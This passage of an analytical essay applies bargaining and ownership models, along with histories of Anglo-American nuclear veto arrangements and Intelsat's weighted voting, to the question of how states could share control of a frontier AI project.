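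A takeover changes the calculation if it leaves the others unable to retaliate. The cheater then collects 30 in every round, which is worth 150. Even if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, trying is better than cooperating whenever the chance of success is above one third. A longer future doesn't change that threshold, because it raises the value of cooperating and of a successful takeover in the same proportion. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on being able to punish a betrayal, because the betrayal may kill him.

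Whether a partner gains by seizing control then depends on what the others could still do afterward, and how soon. Suppose they could reduce its payoff by 25 per round, leaving it with 5.

| When the loss begins | What a successful takeover is worth |
|---|---|
| At once | 25 |
| One round later | 50 |
| Three rounds later | 86 |
| Never | 150 |

Cooperation is worth 50, so the threat clearly deters cheating only if it takes effect at once. If it takes effect one round later, the cheater is no worse off than if it had cooperated. Threats to withhold new chipmaking equipment involve such a delay.

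Fearon doubts that the gunslingers' problem often causes wars on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks a large advantage to moving first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies his theory to artificial superintelligence, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds in building it. The disagreement is partly about how final a victory would be. Future losses could deter a partner from seizing a frontier system, much as they do in ordinary trade, if it would still need the others for chips or markets, but not if the system would soon make it independent of them.

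### Partners who could throw each other out

With three or more partners, some can combine against the rest. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this for governments without strong institutions in a 2006 working paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, and published the final version in 2008. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total power can expel the others, who lose their power for good. Those who remain share the gains in proportion to their power. Everyone wants to stay in, preferably with weak partners, and nobody can make a binding promise. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it is both strong enough to expel the others and safe from a further round of expulsions.

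If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12 and could expel the third. But if 3 and 4 expelled 5, the member with 4 would hold a majority of the remaining 7 and could then expel the member with 3. The weaker partner in every pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

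Now a fourth member arrives with a power of 10. The original three have 12 of the new total of 22, so they can expel the newcomer, and they know they would be safe from one another afterwards. The newcomer is too strong to attract an ally, because it would have a majority in any smaller group it joined. If it could permanently cut its power to 4.5, the members with powers of 3 and 4 would rather keep it and expel the member with 5, since a weaker partner leaves them larger shares. A newcomer with a power of 13 would hold more than half of the total and could rule alone, as a member with 52% of the votes could on any question decided by simple majority.

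A higher voting threshold does not necessarily protect the weakest member. Suppose three members hold 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and expelling anyone takes more than two thirds of the total. The two stronger members together hold three quarters, enough to expel the weakest. The strongest would then hold 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel its partner. The two-thirds rule therefore removes a protection the weakest member had under simple majority, when 56% would have been enough and the two stronger members could not trust each other.

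The model leaves out binding agreements, which partners sometimes have, at least while courts or larger allies back them. It also leaves out gains from cooperation. In the model, the others lose nothing by expelling a member, but in a real project that member may take its money, engineers or machines with it. When the original three expel the member with 10, each one's share of the gains rises by a factor of 22/12, so they benefit only if more than 55% of the project's value survives. A partner strong enough to threaten the others can therefore still be safe from expulsion if they would lose nearly half of the project's value without it.

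### Two vetoes over one asset

A veto can also do damage while everyone stays in the partnership. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Suppose a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, then unexpectedly wants a second print run. The contract doesn't mention one, so whoever owns the press decides, a power the paper calls a residual right of control. If the printer owns the press, it can ask for a larger share of the profit from the second run, and a publisher that expects this will put less effort into the book to begin with. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

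Hart and Moore use a yacht to illustrate how ownership affects the incentive to invest. A chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to one passenger, a rich tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to earn anything from the skill. A three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with him, since another skipper is easy to find. A two-way split would give the chef 120, so he learns the cuisine.

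Next, suppose the chef owns the yacht's galley and the skipper owns its hull. Each has a veto over the yacht, because neither part is any use without the other. The chef, the skipper and the tycoon can now each make an investment worth 240, at a cost of 150, 100 and 100 respectively. Other customers could also use the yacht.

| Investor | Cost | Return if chef and skipper each have a veto | Return if the chef owns everything |
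|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| Skipper | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Tycoon | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Only the skipper invests when two people hold vetoes, but all three invest when there is one owner, and the total gain after costs rises from 140 to 370. The skipper loses nothing in this comparison by giving up the hull, because he needed the chef's consent anyway. More generally, in Hart and Moore's model, no more than one person should have a veto over an asset.

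That conclusion rests on the assumption that people invest in their own skills, which they take with them when they leave. If they invest in the asset itself, Hart and Moore note, joint ownership may be better. Suppose two partners can each add 100 to the value of a data centre, at a cost of 40. If one of them owns it, the other gets no return from investing, so only the owner invests and the total gain is 60. If they own it jointly and split the proceeds, each gets back 50 of the 100 it adds, so both invest and the total gain is 120. At a cost of 60, sole ownership is better, because a sole owner would still invest but joint owners would not.

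An AI project needs both kinds of investment. The data centre and the trained model stay behind when a partner leaves, which favours joint ownership, but the researchers take their skills with them. A trained model also fits the theory badly in one respect. Hart and Moore define ownership as the ability to keep others from using an asset, and an owner loses much of that ability once a partner has a copy of the model.

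In their model, vetoes do no harm when every partner is indispensable, because each could stop the work anyway. They recommend simple majority voting when the asset is useless without more than half of the members but a few could be missing. They also find a limited use for an outsider. When one of two partners owns the asset, the owner keeps the whole return on its own investment and the other may keep only half. Adding an outsider and deciding by majority can let each partner keep two thirds, although the outsider also takes a share. A neutral chair or host country might be worth that share for the more even balance.

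Later versions of the theory are more favorable to restrictions on owners. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note in *Theory of Firm Scope* that taking assets away from someone can improve their incentives, for example by discouraging them from investing just to capture a bigger share. A partner that spends joint money on preparing to work alone would be making that kind of investment.

The hold-up model measures success by how much the partners invest. But governments might accept some hold-up, and the lower investment it causes, in return for a veto that lets them stop a frontier AI system. The model also assumes that the partners always reach an efficient deal eventually, so it can explain why a project is poorly funded but not why it is deadlocked.

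### What the records should show

The models imply different patterns in the history of real partnerships.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | The partner that learned most leaves, buys its release or wins better terms once it can work alone | It keeps the old terms for years after leaving became cheap |
| Commitment problem | The weaker partner withholds knowledge or materials, or forces a dispute, before a large shift in power | Weaker partners foresee the shift and go on contributing freely |
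| Future losses | Partners respect vetoes where the others can retaliate quickly, and ignore them where they can't | A partner respects a veto that it could safely have ignored |
| Self-enforcing coalitions | Smaller partners combine against one that is close to a majority, and a partner with a majority decides alone | Two unequal partners share control for decades with nobody to enforce the terms |
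| Hold-up | Partners with mutual vetoes invest late, duplicate each other's work or demand guaranteed shares | They invest heavily in things that would be worth little outside the partnership |

Timing helps most in telling these explanations apart. If a partner leaves after mastering the technology, that fits the outside-options model. If the weaker partner stops sharing before the technology is finished, the commitment problem is the better explanation.

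After a partner leaves, it is easy to claim that it had a good outside option, because it must have thought it could do better elsewhere. A fair test of that claim needs evidence from before the break, such as a plant the partner had already built or a budget its parliament had approved. Similarly, a partner's decision to stay is little evidence that the agreement was strong unless the partner had a viable alternative.

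## American and British control of nuclear weapons, 1943 to the 1960s

The United States and Britain have shared control of nuclear weapons in two different ways. In 1943 they promised in writing that neither would use an atomic bomb against another country without the other's consent. From 1959 an American officer and a British officer each had to turn a key before the Thor missiles in England could carry out a nuclear strike. The US government got out of the 1943 promise, which covered every bomb it owned, less than eight months after Congress learned of it. Both governments kept to the two-key arrangement, which covered only sixty missiles, until the missiles left England.

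### How Britain got its veto

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in developing an atomic bomb. Its scientists had set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb, and its government had decided to build one. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British were unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, partly because they thought they led in the science. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had already warned Churchill that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell did not want Britain to be at the mercy of another country, however much he trusted it.

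Within a year the positions had reversed. Wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the United States was starting the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb. The Americans restricted what they told the British, the British stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then cut off the exchange altogether. British officials calculated that a separate project would need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel. This made building a bomb alone a poor alternative, and they decided to try the Americans again first. Britain would also soon have little left to trade, as Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, had warned Churchill when he called its early research "a dwindling asset".

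Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It committed the two countries to pool their work on the atomic bomb and never use it against each other. Each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against anyone else or tell a third party about it. In return, Britain gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the US President considered fair, on the grounds that the United States was bearing most of the cost.

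A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the programme of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes over what the agreement meant. Its members would have full information. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project would exchange research freely. The countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants, all of which were in the United States, only under arrangements that the committee approved case by case. The agreement had no voting rule, no end date and no procedure for leaving.

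A year later the two leaders agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British codename for the project, is the text of the agreement. Brown notes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about it. After he died it had no effect, although its terms seemed to give Britain strong protection, since neither side could end the collaboration alone.

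Britain formally used its power under the consent clause once, when it agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee of his government's agreement at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, about a month before Hiroshima. The Americans evidently still thought they needed British consent. But the British wanted to use the bomb too, so the episode is weak evidence of what the Americans, who supplied all the bombs, aircraft and crews, would have done if Britain had refused.

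### The quarrel over "full and effective cooperation"

The trouble began when the war ended. R. Gordon Arneson, who advised the US Secretary of State on atomic energy, later wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history for his colleagues, that the sole object of the Quebec Agreement had been to produce a weapon as quickly as possible for the safety of both countries during the war. After Japan's surrender, Britain wanted its own production programme, the United States hoped for international control through the United Nations, and Congress was preparing a law on atomic energy.

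In October 1945 the British ambassador told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would set up a research establishment covering all aspects of atomic energy, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. In November President Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They left the committee to work out what this cooperation required.

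The committee failed. An American draft would have had each country share the information the others needed for their own programmes. Then the American members pointed out that Article 102 of the UN Charter might require them to register a new agreement with the United Nations, and they worried about how publicity would affect the talks there. Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material. The Americans doubted that they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

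In April 1946 the British proposed recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead of in a formal agreement. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that they would have to report this too, because it changed the basis of the Quebec Agreement. Less than two years later, the three governments recorded new terms in the minutes specifically to avoid registration. These terms suited the United States much better, so the legal objection was probably not the main obstacle in 1946.

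Attlee took the matter to Truman. He argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, where they benefited, but much less readily when Britain would benefit. Truman answered that the November memorandum covered only basic scientific information. He said that nobody had told him it obliged the United States to help build a plutonium reactor, and that he had not signed it on that understanding.

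The Quebec Agreement gave both Truman and Attlee some support. It promised "full and effective" exchange in scientific research but only case-by-case arrangements for large plants, which favoured Truman. Attlee could point out that it used the same phrase for the collaboration as a whole, and that the November memorandum made no exception for plants. The committee was supposed to settle such questions, but its members represented the governments in dispute, so it referred the matter back to them. Attlee asked Mackenzie King to take a strong position on what the phrase meant, and King declined, according to the State Department (1946).

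The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, then made most of the argument irrelevant. It restricted the sharing of nuclear information, including civilian information, and allowed the death penalty for violations. The bill had originally offered some prospect of international exchange. Brown recounts that news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating it, and the section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Most of those who voted for the law didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, so they didn't know that the law conflicted with a promise to Britain.

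In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The main economic ministers were not at the meeting.

### Congress finds the clause

The 1946 Act had created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the American programme and required it to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed. In December 1946 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, asked the State Department to tell the committee about the agreements with Britain, but the department did nothing for months. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the committee's members learned on 5 May 1947 that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, although the American plants were short of it. They learned about the consent clause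 a week later.

Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg were outraged. Vandenberg later said he would accept no arrangement that obliged the United States even to consult another country before using the bomb. Both suggested that Britain give up its share of the Congo ore in return for American financial help. Britain was nearly bankrupt, and Congress would soon vote on the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe.

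Officials feared that a trade of aid for uranium would wreck both policies if it became public, so they decided to keep the two apart, but Vandenberg kept linking them. In November 1947 he approved the government's negotiating plan but warned that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. At the same meeting Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, explained that Britain had wanted the clause partly because it feared it would suffer the reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe.

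In December, Lovett (1947) reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* that the full committee also supported the plan. When talks opened a few days later, he told the British and Canadians that Congress's interest in foreign aid made the matter more urgent and that Congress might intervene if the three countries did not settle their differences.

Secrecy had probably made the clause easier to agree on in 1943. It also meant that Congress had never accepted it and almost nobody in Washington had a reason to defend it. A public promise might have provoked the same anger in 1947, but Congress would at least have had to consider it before passing the 1946 Act.

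### What Britain sold, and for what

Britain controlled uranium that the Americans badly needed. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split newly available ore equally, although the American programme was much larger. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons of uranium, far more than it could use at the time. Hewlett and Duncan found that American plants could run at only a fraction of full capacity without Britain's share of the Congo ore and the stocks in Britain. Britain also had influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, and in South Africa, where the Americans hoped to find their next large supply.

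Before the talks began, the British were already willing to trade the veto for information. In January 1947 the diplomat Roger Makins told Dean Acheson, then the State Department's second-ranking official, that he saw no objection to ending the consent clause as part of a larger settlement. Makins said Britain could manage without American information, but would save time and money if the Americans shared solutions to problems they had already solved.

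The Americans proposed that each country's reserves should last for the same length of time, which would give more uranium to whichever country used more. If the American plants used ten times as much as the British ones, the United States would get ten times the reserve. The British negotiators had authority to discuss only the ore from 1948 and some already set aside for Britain in the Congo. They flew home for new instructions because the American proposal was too complicated to explain by cable.

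London accepted, and the three governments approved the new terms on 7 January 1948. The United States would receive all the Congo ore for two years, and could draw on the British stockpile if that was not enough. Britain would keep enough for its current programme. The governments also dropped the consent clause and the limits on Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

In exchange, Britain received access to American information in nine areas, including health and safety, the properties of reactor materials and the design of some reactors. The Combined Policy Committee had to approve each exchange, and each country's own law still applied. An American official suggested calling the arrangement a modus vivendi, a term diplomats often use for an arrangement between adversaries who have to get along. The British and Canadians objected to the name, though he privately thought it was accurate.

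Two weeks later Lovett told the joint committee that the government had achieved its aims (Lovett 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). It had wanted to end the wartime restrictions on American action, move most of Britain's uranium out of the British Isles, secure more ore for the next few years and remove causes of friction. The British had arrived with orders not to give up "a single pound" of their stockpile. Lovett said the information exchange heavily favoured America. The terms largely support his account, although he had good reason to make the deal sound favourable to the senators who had demanded it.

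The timing was also bad for Britain. It gave up its claim to uranium in one decision, while the United States could decide month by month how much information to release. This created a commitment problem, because once Britain had given up the uranium, it would have less to offer the next time the Americans refused to share information.

The arrangement was in trouble by the summer. In March a British diplomat told the Americans that Britain was developing atomic weapons. Three American scientists then visited Britain and found that its planned reactors were better suited to making plutonium than electricity. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the exchange was now helping Britain make weapons. Lovett replied that the American negotiators had always assumed Britain would do weapons work, and that Britain was keeping its side of the uranium deal.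 The other commissioners overruled Strauss.

In August Strauss learned that an American metallurgist who had already sailed for England had permission to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" with the British. The commission's acting chairman tried to reach the metallurgist by transatlantic telephone and then by cable. That same morning, Hickenlooper and Vandenberg had gone to the Secretary of Defense to complain about the exchange. Arneson later said that exchange continued in the nine areas, but that the United States was more restrictive than Britain would have liked, while consistently receiving most of the available ore.

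Strauss feared that information given to Britain would leak. He did not know that Donald Maclean, the diplomat who brought the news in March, was a Soviet spy. Maclean had helped draft the principles of the new cooperation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who attended a conference on secrecy rules between the three countries in November 1947, was also a Soviet spy. But Fuchs had acquired his most valuable material during the war at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, so restricting what Britain received in 1948 could not undo what he had already passed on.

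### A spoken promise

After Truman suggested to reporters that the United States might use the bomb in the Korean War, Attlee tried to recover some of Britain's old influence. American bombers had been in Britain since 1948 without a clear agreement on how the United States might use them. On 7 December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't make it any better, according to Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

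Truman's advisers had prepared him to make no commitment that restricted American action. The two sentences they drafted the next day for the public statement expressed only his wish to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete Truman's original promise from their minutes, arguing that he had corrected himself. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own. In January 1952 Britain did get a public assurance that the use of American bases on British soil in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. The assurance covered only those bases, where Britain already had some practical power to obstruct the Americans.

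### Britain's own bomb

In 1949 the Americans offered to make bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own programme. This would have given Britain bombs much sooner, but its military chiefs refused because they thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such weapons. Strauss and the two senators opposed a British counter-offer, and the arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended the discussion. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. It then developed a hydrogen bomb, which Churchill hoped would help Britain restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union.

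The 1956 Suez crisis, in which the United States opposed a British and French attack on Egypt, brought British-American relations to their lowest point since the Second World War. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan repaired them, helped by the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which suddenly made Americans feel vulnerable. Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow exchanges of weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

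This result partly contradicts the idea that partners leave once they can work alone. Britain was able to rejoin the partnership because it could build weapons without American help. By 1958 the United States had less to protect, since the Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs and Britain already knew how to make them. The Americans also stood to gain more from the exchange than they had in 1948. Britain qualified for American help only after learning to build bombs itself at great expense, partly by solving problems the Americans had solved years earlier.

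The agreement, which is still in force, covers information, materials and equipment. Brown calls it the first durable nuclear arrangement between the two countries. It did not restore the consent clause, and each government decides alone whether to use its own weapons. The agreement's long life is therefore good evidence that two unequal partners can share nuclear technology for decades, but not that they can share decisions.

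### Two keys

Britain had the bombers for a nuclear force before it had enough bombs, with only ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. The United States agreed to supply the rest under Project E, which later also covered British army weapons. American personnel kept the bombs in secure stores on British air bases, and only the President could release them.

The two governments extended this arrangement to Thor, an American missile that could reach Moscow from England. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated sixty of them from 1959 to 1963. Under an agreement of February 1958, the two governments would decide jointly whether to launch the missiles, and the United States would keep ownership and custody of the warheads, as American law required. At the launch site, the RAF launch officer had a key that allowed the missile to launch, and an American officer had another that armed the warhead.

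| Arrangement | If Britain refused | If the United States refused |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 to 1948 | The United States could drop a bomb anyway and break its promise | Britain had no bomb to use |
| American bombs for British aircraft, from 1957 | British crews would not fly, but American aircraft could carry other bombs | The bombs would stay in their stores |
| Thor missiles, 1959 to 1963 | The missiles would stay on the ground, but the United States could use other weapons | The missile could fly, but with an unarmed warhead |

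Britain's veto was harder to override once it depended on a key. To override a refusal at a Thor site, the Americans would have had to seize British equipment on a British base and persuade someone to operate it. But the key covered only a small part of the American arsenal, while the Quebec Agreement had promised Britain a veto, though a weak one, over all of it. By 1959 the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without asking Britain, including many whose use would have exposed Britain to retaliation.

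Neither government ever had to withhold its key to stop the other from launching. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the RAF had nearly all the Thor missiles ready to launch, but no order came. The crisis showed that the crews could prepare the missiles under joint control, but not whether they would have obeyed if one government had refused to launch.

### One sentry with a rifle

American warheads also went to forces in other countries of NATO, the Western military alliance, where the custody rules looked weaker. Members of the joint committee of Congress toured bases in Europe in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one German base they saw German fighter-bombers on alert with American nuclear bombs attached and German pilots ready to fly, and the only American control they could see was a young sentry with a rifle.

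The formal arrangement was the same as for bombs in a locked store, with the United States owning the weapons and posting a soldier to guard them. But keeping aircraft ready to take off within minutes had removed most of the physical obstacles to using the bombs without permission. In early 1961 the committee told President Kennedy that this American custody was close to a fiction, and doubted that it satisfied the law.

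To prevent unauthorized use, engineers had developed a lock on the weapon itself. The lock, later known as a permissive action link, kept the weapon from arming until someone entered a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. A pilot who took off without permission would then be carrying a bomb he could not set off without enough time and skill to defeat the lock. Unlike an AI kill switch, which has to receive an order to stop, the lock prevents use unless an order to proceed arrives.

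The locks made the American veto much stronger but did not strengthen the host country's, which still depended on its control of the aircraft, the pilots and the base. NATO governments accepted this largely because they would otherwise have had no access to the weapons. The locks also protected these governments against misuse of the weapons by their own officers, a danger the Americans took seriously in countries with a history of military coups.

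### Did the keys work only because the warheads were American?

A sceptic could say that two-key control lasted because it wasn't really shared. On this view, the United States lost little by giving Britain a key and had no need to cheat, because it owned the warheads, kept the codes and could take the weapons home whenever it liked.

The way the missiles were withdrawn supports much of this. In 1962 the United States told Britain that it would stop supporting Thor after October 1964, and Britain decided to retire the missiles. Turkey, which had fifteen American Jupiter missiles under a similar two-key system, had even less say. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove them. The Turkish government could veto a launch, but that gave it no power to keep the missiles.

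The United States accepted the British key less because of who owned the weapons than because it needed launch sites in Europe, which Britain could refuse to provide. In 1957 it had no missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American territory. Each partner had something the other could not copy. Once the United States had long-range missiles at home and on submarines, it needed the British sites much less. Thor was also a poor weapon by then. It stood above ground and took about fifteen minutes to launch, so a Soviet first strike could easily have destroyed it.

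Britain could also leave the arrangement, and in 1962, as soon as it had enough powerful bombs of its own, it stopped using American ones on its main long-range bombers. Its commanders had disliked depending on American permission for about half of their bomber force. Other British forces, which had fewer alternatives, kept American nuclear weapons for much longer, and the last ones supplied under Project E left service in 1992. British dependence therefore helped keep the arrangement in place at least as much as American ownership did.

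The United States could easily leave the arrangement and take its warheads, but it could not fire the missiles from British territory without Britain's consent. Britain's key let it block a launch but gave it no claim on the weapons. This limited veto was easier for the United States to accept than the consent clause of 1943, because it did not stop the Americans from acting elsewhere.

### The fleet that nobody could agree to fire

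The Multilateral Force, which the United States proposed to its NATO allies in the early 1960s, would have gone much further. Its main purpose was to give West Germany a role in nuclear defence without a German bomb. In the best-known version, the participants would have jointly owned 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have had a crew from at least three countries, so that no government could take it for itself. The US Navy tested mixed crewing on the destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* in 1964 and 1965 and found that sailors from several countries could run a ship together.

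Agreeing on who could decide to fire the missiles was much harder. The United States insisted on a veto, so the allies would be paying for missiles they could use only with American consent, and the Americans already had plenty of missiles for that purpose. Without the veto, a majority of the allies might draw the United States into a nuclear war against its will. American officials hinted that they might reconsider if Europe united politically. That prospect was too distant to satisfy those who wanted Europe to make the decision, but it still worried those who feared that Germany would make it.

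Giving every participant a veto would also have made the fleet a weaker deterrent. If seven governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing to fire in a desperate situation, and decided independently, all seven would agree less than half the time. That might reassure people worried about accidents, but the fleet was meant to convince the Soviet Union that an attack on Europe would bring a nuclear response.

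France wanted its own weapons under its own command and refused to take part. Britain, which had its own weapons, proposed a different force in which it would keep a veto. The Soviet Union objected to anything that might bring West Germany closer to controlling nuclear weapons. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree, and the plan faded. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty then prohibited states with nuclear weapons from transferring control over them to any recipient. The United States could still station weapons with its allies under its own custody, and it still does.

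## Intelsat: weighted votes in a jointly owned satellite system, 1964 to 2001

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to do this alone, but in 1964 it took on allies as co-owners, with votes weighted by each member's expected use of the network. At first the United States kept a majority of the votes, a veto over every important decision and the job of running the satellites. By 1979 it had given up all three. The members continued to own the network jointly until they privatised it in 2001.

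### Why the leader shared

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, traces the American decision to April 1961. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. The United States was behind in rockets but ahead in communications satellites, so a global network looked like a quick victory. Kennedy's government also wanted the network to reach developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. According to Cowhey and Aronson's *Great Satellite Shootout*, American officials hoped joint ownership would show a commitment to the shared, peaceful use of space.

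Without an international project, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own satellite network. Its planned satellites needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly the busy routes between America and Europe. In 1962 Congress therefore created Comsat, a private company, to set up a global system with other countries, though the government had not asked those countries first.

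European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. They had some bargaining power because each country had to build a ground station or let someone else build one, and because the international body that allocated the radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate within a few years, when they expected to be stronger. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to give up later influence in order to control those decisions. This avoided the commitment problem in Fearon's model, where the weaker side has to worry about a partner that is getting stronger.

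### Who could block what

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. The fifteen European members together had 30.5%, including 0.05% for Vatican City. The system was estimated to cost $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million and the Vatican's to $100,000.

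The negotiators had based the quotas mainly on forecasts of 1968 long-distance telephone traffic, according to the American proposal of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. Domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

When new members joined, every founder's quota would shrink in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total. The United States started with 61.0%, so it would keep at least 83% of that, or 50.6%. MacAskill and Hadshar give its starting share as 60.1%, apparently because two digits were swapped. That figure can't be right if the 17% limit protected the American majority, because 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%.

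Decisions were up to a committee of the larger members and of smaller ones that had combined their votes. Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. These included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, charges to users and the quotas of new members. For some of the fourteen, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within sixty days.

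| Decision | Votes needed at the original quotas | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | The United States |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5 | The United States, or others with more than 26.5 |
| Some of these after sixty days | 69.5 | The United States, or others with more than 30.5 |

The European members had 30.5 votes, enough to block an important decision if they stayed together. But if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, and Britain, France or West Germany joined them, the extra votes would exceed 12.5 and the other Europeans could no longer block the decision.

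After sixty days, the Europeans could no longer block a decision by themselves. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, exactly enough to pass a decision with the United States. This was useful to the Americans, who had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. But the Europeans could still block a decision if any one of the three joined them, even Japan with its 2.0%.

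The lower requirement applied only to decisions about the first satellites and basic global coverage. It kept a dispute from blocking the initial network, without giving the United States the same advantage in decisions about later improvements. A united Europe could still block decisions indefinitely on matters the lower requirement didn't cover, such as user charges and Comsat's pay for running the system.

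New members could weaken the Europeans much more than the Americans. The 12.5 points of extra votes needed for an important decision could come from any member, and that requirement stayed fixed while the European quotas shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan could together give the United States enough support to pass any such decision against a united Europe. The American veto was much safer, because it would have held until the American share fell to just under 44%, well below the guaranteed minimum.

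### Comsat's two jobs

Comsat represented the United States on the committee and managed the network for all the members. As manager, it prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose most contractors and operated the satellites. It also signed the standard agreements that gave members satellite capacity, as *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records. On ordinary matters, Comsat could use its votes on the committee to approve proposals it had made as manager.

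The other members had some protection. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, and approval required votes from outside the United States. Comsat had to give representatives the information they needed to do their job, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs. When bids were comparable in price, quality and delivery, the committee and Comsat were supposed to spread the work among members roughly in line with their quotas.

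Members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own network. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets. A 1965 directive banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, according to MacAskill and Hadshar. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, so the American monopoly on rockets probably discouraged rivals more than any voting rule did.

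### What the unanimous votes show

Most decisions under the interim agreement were unanimous. The committee had to try for unanimity and could vote only if that failed, so the unanimous decisions do not show that the weights were unimportant. A European member that objected to a launch contract knew it would probably lose after sixty days unless Canada, Australia or Japan joined it. Comsat knew it could not raise user charges if Europe united against it, so both sides had a reason to settle before a vote.

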